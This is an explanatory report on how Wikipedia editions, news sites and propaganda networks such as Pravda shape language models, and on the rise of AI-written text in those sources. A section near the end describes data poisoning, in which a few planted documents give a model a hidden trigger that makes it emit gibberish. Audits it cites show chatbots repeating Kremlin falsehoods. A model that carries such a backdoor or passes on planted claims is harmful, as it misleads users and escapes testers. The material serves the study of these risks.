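On prompts like the one about prayer, a model that took the setting into account would rarely favor the Western word, so it would score close to zero. But the models often favored that word, including some trained mainly on Arabic. When asked for stories, models also tended to portray characters with Arab names as poor and traditional.

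This study came closer than most to isolating Wikipedia's effect. The researchers compared six Arabic corpora and concluded that common sources such as Wikipedia may be poorly suited to training a culturally aware model unless developers adjust them. An Arabic encyclopedia might carry a lot of Western content because its volunteers translate many articles from English and because encyclopedias are supposed to cover subjects like Hollywood and the French Revolution. People don't usually consult one to learn about everyday life, such as what families in Amman eat. The researchers did not train one large model with Wikipedia and another without it, so they could describe what the corpora contain but not measure how much each one contributed to a model's preferences.

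A 2025 follow-up by Naous and Wei Xu suggests that missing Arab content does not fully explain the models' bias, so adding more Arabic text would not necessarily fix it. Using a larger set of 58,086 names in both languages, they found that models handled Arab and Western names more evenly in English than in Arabic. In Arabic, the models had trouble even with some names that were very common in the training data. Many Arab names are also ordinary words, like Grace or Mark in English, and some resemble words in Persian, Urdu or other languages that use the same script. The way models split Arabic into tokens made the confusion worse.

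### American English as the default

Spelling is a much easier thing to measure than values, because it is clear what counts as American. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", and followed them from training data to finished models. For each pair, they calculated

American share = American uses / (American uses + British uses)

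and then combined the shares for each of six corpora.

| Corpus | American share of spellings | American share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (books) | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| Dolma (mixed, sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% |
| RedPajama (mixed, sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% |

Wikipedia was the least American of the six on both measures. One likely reason is its rule that an article closely tied to an English-speaking country should use that country's English, so an article on Mumbai follows Indian usage. It is hard to blame Wikipedia in particular for models writing American English, since adding more of it to the training mix would make the mix slightly less American.

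Post-training data also leaned American. In 21 public datasets of material such as example conversations and ratings, Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million uses of words from their list, 76.2% of them American. The American share ranged from 65.3% to 89.7% across the datasets.

The preference for American English also exists inside the models. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, were tested first, and most of the nine needed more tokens for British forms than for American ones, by 13% to 19% for vocabulary and usually 3% to 5% for spelling. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer splits every word on the test list exactly as GPT-4's does, because the company built it on OpenAI's. The researchers also compared pairs of sentences that had the same number of tokens and differed only in the British or American form. All ten models tested had a higher loss on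 the British version. In each of the five model families, the gap was wider after post-training, although the comparison does not prove that post-training widened it.

The researchers asked ten models questions and scored each reply by how often its short phrases occur in American and in British books. On questions suited to an encyclopedia, 69% to 79% of replies counted as American, and on more conversational questions, 66% to 77% did. When the researchers explicitly asked for British English, 42% to 70% of replies to the encyclopedic questions still counted as American.

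These last figures probably overstate slightly how often the models keep using American English. On news articles whose origin was known, the scoring method was right 93% of the time, but its published error rates imply that it labelled about one in ten British articles as American. A model writing perfect British English might therefore still score around 10%. The models are also old by now; the newest dates from early 2025. It is not obvious what share of American English would be fair, because the United States has more native English speakers than any other country, while schools in India, Nigeria and Australia mostly teach British conventions.

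The study followed one preference through every stage but didn't change any of the data, so it shows a consistent pattern but doesn't establish a cause. American spelling does most readers no harm. Vocabulary can matter more, because "first floor" usually means the floor at street level in American English and the one above it in British English.

### When Wikipedia is most of a language

Wikipedia is a very small share of the text available in English. In Pashto, its share depends on how much other text has been collected. Rahman puts the Pashto Wikipedia at about 6 million words. That is equal to 40% of one older Pashto corpus (about 15 million words) and 19% of another (about 31 million), but only 0.5% of Rahman's own corpus of 1.25 billion words. His count of the Wikipedia text actually in that corpus is higher, at 13.6 million words, or 1.1%. Pashto has 60 million speakers and several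 international broadcasters, but a language with 60,000 speakers does not have a billion words of text to collect.

Some models learned certain languages from nothing but Wikipedia. Google's multilingual BERT, released in 2018, trained on 104 language editions of the encyclopedia and no other text. It analyses text and is not a chatbot, but researchers used it very widely. To keep English from swamping everything else, Google raised each language's share of the text to the power 0.7 before deciding how often to sample it:

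sampling weight = (share of text)^0.7

If English has 1,000 times as much text as another language, sampling with an exponent of 0.7 means the model sees English only about 126 times as often (1,000^0.7 ≈ 126). Relative to English, each page in the smaller language comes up about eight times as often as it otherwise would. This helps the model learn the smaller language, but it also repeats any errors in those pages more often.

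One of the 104 languages was Scots, a close relative of English spoken in Scotland. In August 2020, it emerged that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on Scots Wikipedia, at least a third of the total. Many were English with the spelling altered to suggest a Scottish accent. Robert McColl Millar, a professor of Scottish language at the University of Aberdeen, said the articles showed very limited knowledge of modern Scots or its earlier forms. The teenager apologised, and volunteers deleted most of the articles. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to 40,000 in 2021, and now has 34,043.

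The teenager had been writing for years before anyone outside the project paid attention, so multilingual BERT almost certainly learned a good deal of its Scots from him. Deleting the articles could not change that model, and copies remain in old web snapshots. The damage may also spread through language identifiers, which developers use to sort web pages when building corpora. A popular one from Facebook, fastText, was trained partly on Wikipedia. If its examples of Scots were misspelt English, it could let more misspelt English into a Scots corpus and throw out pages written by Scots speakers. Nobody seems to have measured how much this happened.

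### The end of Greenlandic Wikipedia

Machine translation lets people produce in an afternoon as much faulty text as the Scots editor wrote in years. On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's volunteer Language Committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, according to the decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some came from early experimental translation programs and later ones from tools such as Google Translate, and the committee thought the resulting nonsense could harm the language. It moved what was left to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop trial editions.

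Greenlandic is especially hard for such tools. It uses one long word where English or Danish would use a phrase or a whole sentence, so most words in a text are very rare in the tools' training data or absent from it. The tools also have few texts in both Greenlandic and Danish to learn from. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, drawing on a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, describes grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who could not read it.

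A team collecting text in hundreds of languages cannot read most of them, and an automatic filter trained on bad Greenlandic will accept more of it. If the next translation program learns from these pages, and another well-meaning outsider uses it to write articles, those articles will repeat the errors. In the same investigation, volunteers who knew the editions of four African languages well estimated, without a count, that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Large editions receive bad translations too, but they have more people to catch them. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a case in which editors noticed errors that paid translators had introduced with the help of language models.

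Deleting a poor Wikipedia edition is not clearly best for a model if no other text in that language is available. Rahman's experiment with leaving out the Pashto Wikipedia is weak evidence for keeping such text, and people who know Pashto had written a fair amount of that edition. For Greenlandic, a few hundred pages from a newspaper or a school reader would probably teach a model more than thousands of machine-translated ones.

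### One event in several encyclopedias

Even well-maintained Wikipedia editions can differ from one another. The English article on the Falklands War uses that name, while the Spanish one is titled *Guerra de las Malvinas*, after the Argentine name for the islands. Both titles follow the rules because each is the usual name in its language. Someone writing in Spanish will also have more Argentine memoirs and newspapers available, so the two articles can both follow the neutrality rule and still leave readers with different ideas of who behaved badly.

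In 2010, Brent Hecht and Darren Gergle matched articles across 25 language editions of Wikipedia and found that about three quarters of the subjects appeared in only one, which left no second article to compare. The figure is probably lower now, because the editions have grown a great deal since, partly through translation from one another.

A model seems to rely more on texts in the language of the question, so differences between Wikipedia's language editions can affect its answers. In 2024, Bryan Li and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories in the languages of the countries that claimed them, and the models often assigned the same territory to different countries depending on the language. Wikipedia's editions may have contributed, but so may newspapers, schoolbooks and, in some countries, state media. The researchers did not vary the training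 data to test which sources were responsible.

Languages with little text have the opposite problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that models carry some facts over from English, so a model asked in Pashto about a battle that Pashto sources barely mention may give the English account in Pashto. This is useful for finding the battle's date, but someone who asks who started the fighting gets a foreign version of events and can't tell that from the language of the answer. Answers from a chatbot that searches the web can also vary because it may retrieve the Spanish article for one user and the English article for the next.

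## Can people change models on purpose by editing Wikipedia or publishing news?

People can change what a chatbot finds when it searches the web, sometimes within days. They can probably also change what a model learns in training about a subject that few other texts cover, but nobody seems to have shown this for a commercial model. Those who have tried, or may have tried, include volunteers who add sourced facts to Wikipedia within its rules and the people behind Russian websites that publish millions of articles almost nobody reads. A nationalist group that controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade was probably not thinking of language models, but models may have learned from its articles.

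### 125 edits about animal welfare

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a loose group of volunteers who add information about the treatment of animals to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 of their edits on 115 pages. One describes a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from battery cages and a campaign group's complaint that progress was slow. The edits are factual and have survived normal review by other editors, according to the paper, but the volunteers deliberately make animal welfare more prominent.

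The researchers used two methods of data attribution. The first, TrackStar, compares gradients. A text's gradient is the list of small changes that training on it would make to a model's weights. If a document and a question would push the weights in similar directions, the document gets a high score. Suppose a model had only two weights, and the question would raise the first by 3 and the second by 1. A document that would raise them by 2 and 1 scores

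(3 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 7

A document that would raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 3 scores 3 − 3 = 0. The real method compares far longer lists and rescales them, so that a document can't score highly just because it has a large gradient.

The researchers used TrackStar with Llama 3.1 8B to rank 72 sections of Wikipedia articles. The volunteers had written 36 of them, and the other 36 came from the same articles but covered matters such as company history. By chance, the volunteers' sections would make up 50% of the top five. They made up 68% for 80 questions about animal welfare and 52% for 90 other questions about the same companies and people.

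The second method, MAGIC, estimates how much worse a model would predict a question's text if one document had been missing from its training. It works backwards through a whole training run and adds up the document's effects. The researchers gave a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, further training on 118 of the volunteers' passages and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They did this five times with the documents in different orders. Every time, the volunteers had written all ten of the most influential documents for the welfare questions, and between four and six of the top ten for the other questions.

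To check MAGIC, the researchers left out groups of documents and compared the order of the effects with the order MAGIC had predicted. The two matched in all ten runs. The paper gives the probability of a match by chance in a single run as less than 10⁻²³, which can't be right, because five groups have only 120 possible orders. Ten matches out of ten are still good evidence that the method worked.

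Finally, the researchers trained one copy of the small model on the volunteers' passages and another on the random ones, then measured each copy's perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the volunteers' passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

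On welfare text, the copy trained on the volunteers' passages had 32% lower perplexity than the copy trained on random passages, and 29% lower than the original model.

### Do the edits reach commercial models?

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the edits "have already shaped how frontier language models handle animal welfare topics". Their experiments don't show this.

TrackStar can score any document, even one the model has never seen, so the ranking is not evidence that Llama 3.1 learned anything from the edits. A section about a supermarket's eggs predictably scores higher on a question about those eggs than a section about the supermarket's finances, and a keyword search would probably have produced a similar ranking. Because the researchers ranked the 72 sections only against each other, the result doesn't show how much any of them matters compared with trillions of tokens of other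 text.

The other two tests are better evidence of cause because they involved training. But the random passages used for comparison were about unrelated subjects, so almost any text about farm animals might have done better, even text promoting meat. The researchers accept that a future study should use welfare text by other writers. The perplexity test also seems to have used the same passages that the models had trained on. The abstract calls the welfare text "held-out", but the methods section describes no separate set. Training on a text nearly always makes a model better at predicting it, so this improvement doesn't show that the model has acquired the text's values. The copy trained on random passages also improved on those passages, by 26%.

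Each edit had a small effect, even in such a tiny training set. On average, removing an edit would have raised the loss on welfare questions by 0.003 to 0.004 more than removing a random passage. If this is the loss per token, as is usual, a token's probability would have fallen from 10% to about 9.96%.

The researchers acknowledge that these tests did not have chatbots answer questions. A model that better predicts the words "cage-free by 2027" may give a more accurate answer about a supermarket's eggs but still not mention hens when someone asks where to shop.

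The paper discloses that Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians and that Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. These ties are no reason to distrust the measurements, but the paper also promotes Wikipedia editing as a cheap tool for campaigners, so it would be good for people with no stake in the result to repeat the experiment.

The claim about commercial models rests on a calculation. Brazilek and colleagues compare a model trained on 15 trillion tokens with their own small one, which they assume was trained on about 1 trillion. They then assume that developers give Wikipedia three times its normal weight and also go through it three times, so that the edits are diluted by a factor of only

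15 ÷ (3 × 3) ≈ 1.7

This probably counts the same repetition twice, since developers usually upweight a source by repeating it. A bigger mistake is to start from effects measured after the short extra training, in which the volunteers wrote half or all of the text, rather than after the small model's original training on a trillion tokens or more. If each of the 118 passages has 300 tokens and a developer trains on all of them nine times, they make up about one in every 47 million tokens of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

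The edits may have more effect than that figure suggests where little other text covers the subject. A regional supermarket's egg policy might appear on only five web pages. If one of them is the supermarket's Wikipedia article, an edit could largely determine what a model learns about the policy. Brazilek and colleagues point out that news sites and trade magazines often report the same facts, which would reinforce the edits, but then the model would have learned most of those facts anyway. The edits are most likely to affect a model's answers about little-known companies and politicians, and would probably have hardly any effect on its answers about factory farming in general.

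Search is a surer route for campaigners, because it doesn't depend on training at all.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

Other editors can normally shorten or remove an addition that gives one subject too much space. This safeguard fails if the people who made the addition also run the site. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how this happened on Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020. A small group of administrators, volunteers with extra powers such as blocking users, introduced far-right bias and falsehoods. When other editors objected, the administrators reversed their edits and blocked or banned them.

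One example is Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a "concentration and extermination camp". From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave much lower victim counts from known Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' estimates. A reader who didn't recognise the names could have thought the article was balanced.

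The Serbian edition had a similar language, similar readers and its own nationalists, but no group took it over. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors of both editions, to find out why. A founder of the Serbian edition said he gave administrator rights to anyone who kept editing for a month, and this produced a politically mixed group. On the Croatian edition, the founders became less active between 2005 and 2007. Their successors appointed friends and settled disputes in private chats. The researchers conclude that the Croatian edition was vulnerable because it was worth capturing, had closed its leadership to outsiders early on, and relied on personal ties more than written rules.

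This is a plausible explanation, but two editions and 15 interviews are too few to test it. Some interviewees recalled events from more than 15 years earlier. Serbian also has more native speakers than Croatian (about 7.3 million versus 4.9 million), which makes it easier to find editors who will resist.

By 2020, volunteers had removed many of the Croatian administrators, and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders. The Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, a summary by the same researchers, calls the edition an outlier and says the problem is now largely fixed. But according to The Signpost, the Wikimedia Foundation's own 2021 assessment warned that nationalists could capture the edition again, and that Wikipedia's procedures for dealing with such cases across all languages had failed.

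Nobody seems to have measured how the capture affected language models. Google's multilingual BERT, the text-analysis model trained only on Wikipedia, learned its Croatian from this edition while the group controlled it. Old copies of the articles probably remain in web archives that developers still use. A chatbot's answer in Croatian about Jasenovac could draw on one of those copies, the corrected article, Croatian newspapers, or Serbian and Bosnian pages, whose languages are close enough to Croatian to help. Jasenovac is well documented, so the old article may have little influence. The risk of repeating the old edition's errors is greater when the subject is a minor Ustaše official whom few other pages mention.

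A university group could cheaply test whether editing Wikipedia changes a model's answers. It could further train one copy of a small model on the Croatian Wikipedia of 2018, train another copy the same way on today's version, and ask both about the same events.

A takeover of the English edition would be much harder. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes how Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, objected in November 2025 to its article titled "Gaza genocide", which stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide. Wales wanted it to say that various governments and organisations had used or rejected that description. Other editors were angry, and one told him that he was "just an editor". Wilmot also reports that chatbots' reliance on Wikipedia has drawn its editors into political conflicts and encouraged its critics. If so, small editions are the easier targets.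 The Croatian edition averaged only 181 active editors a month from 2016.

### News sites with almost no readers

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites, unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper, that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. By one estimate the network published 3.6 million articles that year, yet one of its English sites had only about 955 visitors a month. Because of this mismatch, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suggested that the articles are meant for AI systems. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM is short for large language model).

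NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published the best-known audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, presenting each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. For example, six chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine.

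Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the falsehood or asked for it, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it came with a warning to be cautious. The 33% is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary users get propaganda.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Working from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network's sites in 34 answers (8%). Only four of those answers used the site to support a false claim, though only one of the other 30 explicitly identified it as a source of disinformation.

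Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that the mainstream press had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of questions. They therefore find little support for grooming and attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable information.

That argument is weak, because publishing a huge number of articles should work best on subjects where there is little else to read. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, makes much the same point, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, writes that hostile states may attempt grooming by targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network translates everything, whether or not the Western press has covered it, and doesn't seem to choose obscure subjects. But a network that publishes millions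 of articles will fill many gaps without choosing them. The study was also small, with only 13 prompts that each account for 32 of the 416 answers, so different prompts could have changed the result considerably.

Later audits confirm that results depend heavily on the choice of questions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. The British think tank Demos asked five models about claims from one Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study.

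Greene and Shapiro, whose much larger audit found low rates of propaganda, attribute the alarming results of earlier studies mainly to the small scale of those studies. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) also reports that when responses do include the Kremlin's view of events, they cast doubt on it more than half the time. This finding and GDI's can both be right, because most people ask about well-covered subjects, which chatbots handle fairly well, while a few ask about a laboratory or local official mentioned only on propaganda sites.

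### From training or from search?

Some of the false answers must have come from search. NewsGuard asked the chatbots whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, a claim based on a staged video. One chatbot said they had, citing a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on 6 March, and no developer could have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in that time.

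The origin of other answers is less clear. About 151 of the 450 chatbot answers NewsGuard collected repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a false story on the network, and some of those may have been refuting it. At least 95 answers therefore repeated a claim without such a link. The chatbots may have found the claim on another website, learned it in training, or simply repeated it from a leading question.

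*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around the country's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. A citation doesn't mean that the assistant agreed with the source, so these figures measure exposure to propaganda more than belief in it. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve documents, and GDI also attributes its results to retrieval.

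The network could still affect models through training. If its articles average 400 tokens, a year's output comes to 1.4 billion tokens, about a third of the size of English Wikipedia. Deduplication would remove many of the articles, but not the translations. In a language with little text online, such as Irish, even a small part of this output might be noticeable. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* excluded the network's sites from their training data because of this risk.

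DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia articles have cited the network as a source. Some developers favour pages that Wikipedia cites, so a propaganda article that an editor cited carelessly could get into a training corpus that way, although nobody has shown that one did.

Propagandists have reasons to exaggerate what they can achieve. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

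Auditors could check whether a model learned a claim in training or found it through search by repeating each question with search off, as long as the claim was old enough to have been in the training data.

### Why a hidden behaviour is easier to plant than a belief

Deliberately adding harmful text to training data is called data poisoning. In October 2025, Anthropic and several partners reported that a small number of documents could train a model to adopt a narrow behaviour, such as producing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number needed stayed roughly the same as the models and their training data grew, although many people had assumed it would have to increase with the size of the corpus. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the finding holds for the biggest commercial models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational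 Propaganda* (2026) warns that hostile text could enter a corpus through ordinary websites, even if the attacker knows little about how the developer collects data.

It doesn't follow that the same number of documents could convince a model that Jasenovac was a labour camp. Suppose that 200 planted documents follow a made-up phrase with gibberish. The phrase appears nowhere else, so everything the model reads about it points the same way. Now suppose that 200 planted documents call Jasenovac a labour camp while 20,000 others call it an extermination camp. The false version makes up

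200 ÷ (200 + 20,000) ≈ 1%

of what the model reads on the question. More text about cooking or football would change neither proportion, which may be why the number of documents needed for the made-up phrase hardly depends on the size of the corpus. But a larger corpus will usually contain more accurate accounts of Jasenovac too, so anyone trying to change that belief would have to keep adding documents to maintain even the 1%.

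The planted behaviour is also harder for a developer to discover, because the gibberish appears only if a tester happens to use the trigger phrase, while a false belief about Jasenovac shows up as soon as someone asks about the camp.

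## Is AI-written text changing Wikipedia and news as sources?

Wikipedia and news both now contain AI-written text, though the measured amounts are fairly small. Detectors flagged about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024 and about 9% of American newspaper articles in the summer of 2025. Across the web, almost a quarter of pages contained some AI-written text by August 2026. English Wikipedia has since banned most AI-written text, and Elon Musk's AI company has built an entire encyclopedia from it.

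The worry is that models will learn more and more from other models. Suppose a model has learned the wrong founding date for a village brass band from Wikipedia. A local reporter asks a chatbot to write about the band's anniversary and prints the date. A Wikipedia editor then cites the story as a source for the date, and the next model trains on both pages. The error now appears twice, in different words, so it looks independently confirmed. The chatbot may also have invented a name for the band's first conductor, which the next model could learn too. Journalists copied from Wikipedia long before chatbots existed, but a chatbot makes the copying quicker, and the reporter may not know about it.

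### How detectors work

AI detectors look for statistical signs that a model wrote a text. Some, such as Pangram, are models that a company has trained on examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, an open-source detector, doesn't need such examples. It relies on the tendency of models to choose words that other models also consider likely, which gives AI-written text a low perplexity. Some subjects call for unusual words whoever is writing, so Binoculars uses a second model to adjust for this:

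score = ln(perplexity of the text) / ln(cross-perplexity)

Cross-perplexity measures how unlikely one model's predictions for a text are by the other model's probabilities. Dividing a top figure of 2.0 by a bottom figure of 2.5 gives a score of 0.8. A lower score makes it more likely that a model wrote the text, and researchers choose the cut-off.

Any cut-off will miss some AI text and flag some human text. If a share p of articles is AI-written, and a detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

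share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made the first estimate of AI-written text in Wikipedia in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They ran two detectors, Binoculars and the commercial tool GPTZero, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set the cut-offs so that each detector would flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people wrote with AI. GPTZero flagged 5.36% of the new articles. Subtracting the 1% leaves 4.36%, which the researchers treat as the minimum share written with AI. If GPTZero caught only half of the AI-written articles, the true share would be 8.9%.

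False alarms matter more when someone has to judge a single article. By these figures, up to 18% of the articles GPTZero flagged were written by people. Only 45 new articles (1.5% of the sample) and no old ones were flagged by both detectors, so those 45 are very probably AI-written.

Brooks and colleagues found lower rates in German, French and Italian, but this may be mostly due to detector error. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that Binoculars caught only 15% of the AI writing that wasn't in English. Binoculars can also mistake old, human-written Wikipedia articles for AI writing, because the models it uses were trained on Wikipedia text and can easily predict it.

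### What the detectors have found

Brooks and colleagues read the editing history of the 45 pages that both detectors flagged. Eight of the pages promoted organisations such as small businesses and restaurants, and another eight promoted a political view. One editor changed the result of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", then created a new AI-written article about the same conflict. Wikipedia later removed the pages and banned the editor. Other flagged pages were well organised and well sourced. Their editors apparently knew about snake breeds or fungi and used a model to help with the writing.

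Newer figures for Wikipedia are scarce. *WETBench* (2025), a test for detectors, cites one later estimate, by Huang and colleagues (2025). They used changes in word frequency to put the influence of language models at roughly 1% to 2% in some subject categories. Both estimates predate the ban.

For news, the main source is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). According to Visokay and colleagues' summary, it checked 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers and found signs of AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. The researchers used Pangram, then ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero agreed about 392 of the AI group and 490 of the human group. If those rates hold for the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged

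0.09 × 0.784 + 0.91 × 0.02 ≈ 0.089

or 8.9% of articles, almost the same total but a partly different set. The comparison left out articles that Pangram considered a mix of human and AI writing, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the total is clearly more trustworthy than the verdict on any one article.

The figures for the web are higher. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* sampled 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. Of the pages in the July 2026 crawl that carried a date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. That share includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample.

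Visokay and colleagues estimate 24% for August 2026. Their figure is lower largely because they counted all pages, including those from before ChatGPT. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrected for the detector's false positives and false negatives. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as sites for dog-walking services and roofing contractors, and 11.6% on the few hundred most connected sites, which include Wikimedia's. Since early 2025, the overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

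The newspaper audit, Pew, and Visokay and colleagues all used versions of Pangram, so their findings are not fully independent. Pew found that the free version it used flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, a small error compared with 35%. None of the detectors checks whether a text is true.

### Wikipedia's ban

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to delete some AI-written articles without the usual week of discussion. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, the signs they look for include made-up references and leftover chatbot phrases such as "Up to my last training update".

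On 20 March 2026, editors tightened Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, by a vote that Quartz reports as 40 to 2. The guideline now prohibits using the models to generate or rewrite article content. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the earlier version had banned only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still ask a model for small improvements to their own writing. They may also use one to translate an article into English if they know the other language well enough to check the result.

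Under Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, anyone may undo that person's edits without reviewing each one. Another editor can restore the text after checking that its sources are reliable and support it. Under the rules, editors should not act on style alone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot.

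Sources are the main difficulty with AI-written articles. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, says that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a claim to the source that supports it. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, reports finding this failure in every piece of student work that the AI detector Pangram flagged. Wiki Education tested Pangram on years of old student work before adopting it, and it flagged nothing from before late 2022. Its instructors treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student. Some flagged passages turned out to have been in the Wikipedia article before the student edited it.

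Nobody seems to have measured how much AI text the ban keeps out. The ban covers only the English edition, while small editions have long had the worst problems with machine-made text, mostly translations. It also restricts only how editors write, so they can still cite AI-written newspaper stories. An editor who carefully summarises such a story in her own words can follow the rule and still bring a chatbot's mistake into the encyclopedia.

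### An encyclopedia written by a model

Musk launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered too liberal. Grok, his company's chatbot, writes the articles. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. By early 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

Grokipedia started with 885,279 articles and now has more than 6 million. Musk said his programmers had told Grok to work through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Triedman and Mantzarlis used embeddings to compare nearly all of Grokipedia's original articles with Wikipedia's. Articles with a notice crediting Wikipedia had an average similarity of 0.90, and the others 0.77, where 1 means identical. The scores measure similarity in meaning, not the share of words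 Grok copied.

In May 2026, researchers in Dublin published a study comparing 17,790 of Wikipedia's most edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that Grok had extensively rewritten 66% of the articles. Overall, both encyclopedias drew on left-leaning news sources to a similar degree, but Grokipedia cited more right-leaning news sources than Wikipedia did in articles on religion, history, literature and art.

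The study judged an article's political leaning by the outlets it cites, but an article can cite a left-leaning newspaper to attack it. However, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes earlier research that looked at how the articles present their subjects and found a similar result. Both encyclopedias mostly leaned left, and Grokipedia was modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. On this evidence, Grok changed the slant on some subjects and kept much of Wikipedia's slant on others.

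Grokipedia's sources are worse on average. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of its articles cite a website on Wikipedia's blacklist, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's own. That test favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise. But Wikipedia also does better on outside ratings, with 27.4% of its citations going to websites with good scores, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia does cite more academic websites, though, and its articles are so much longer that it has about twice as many citations in total.

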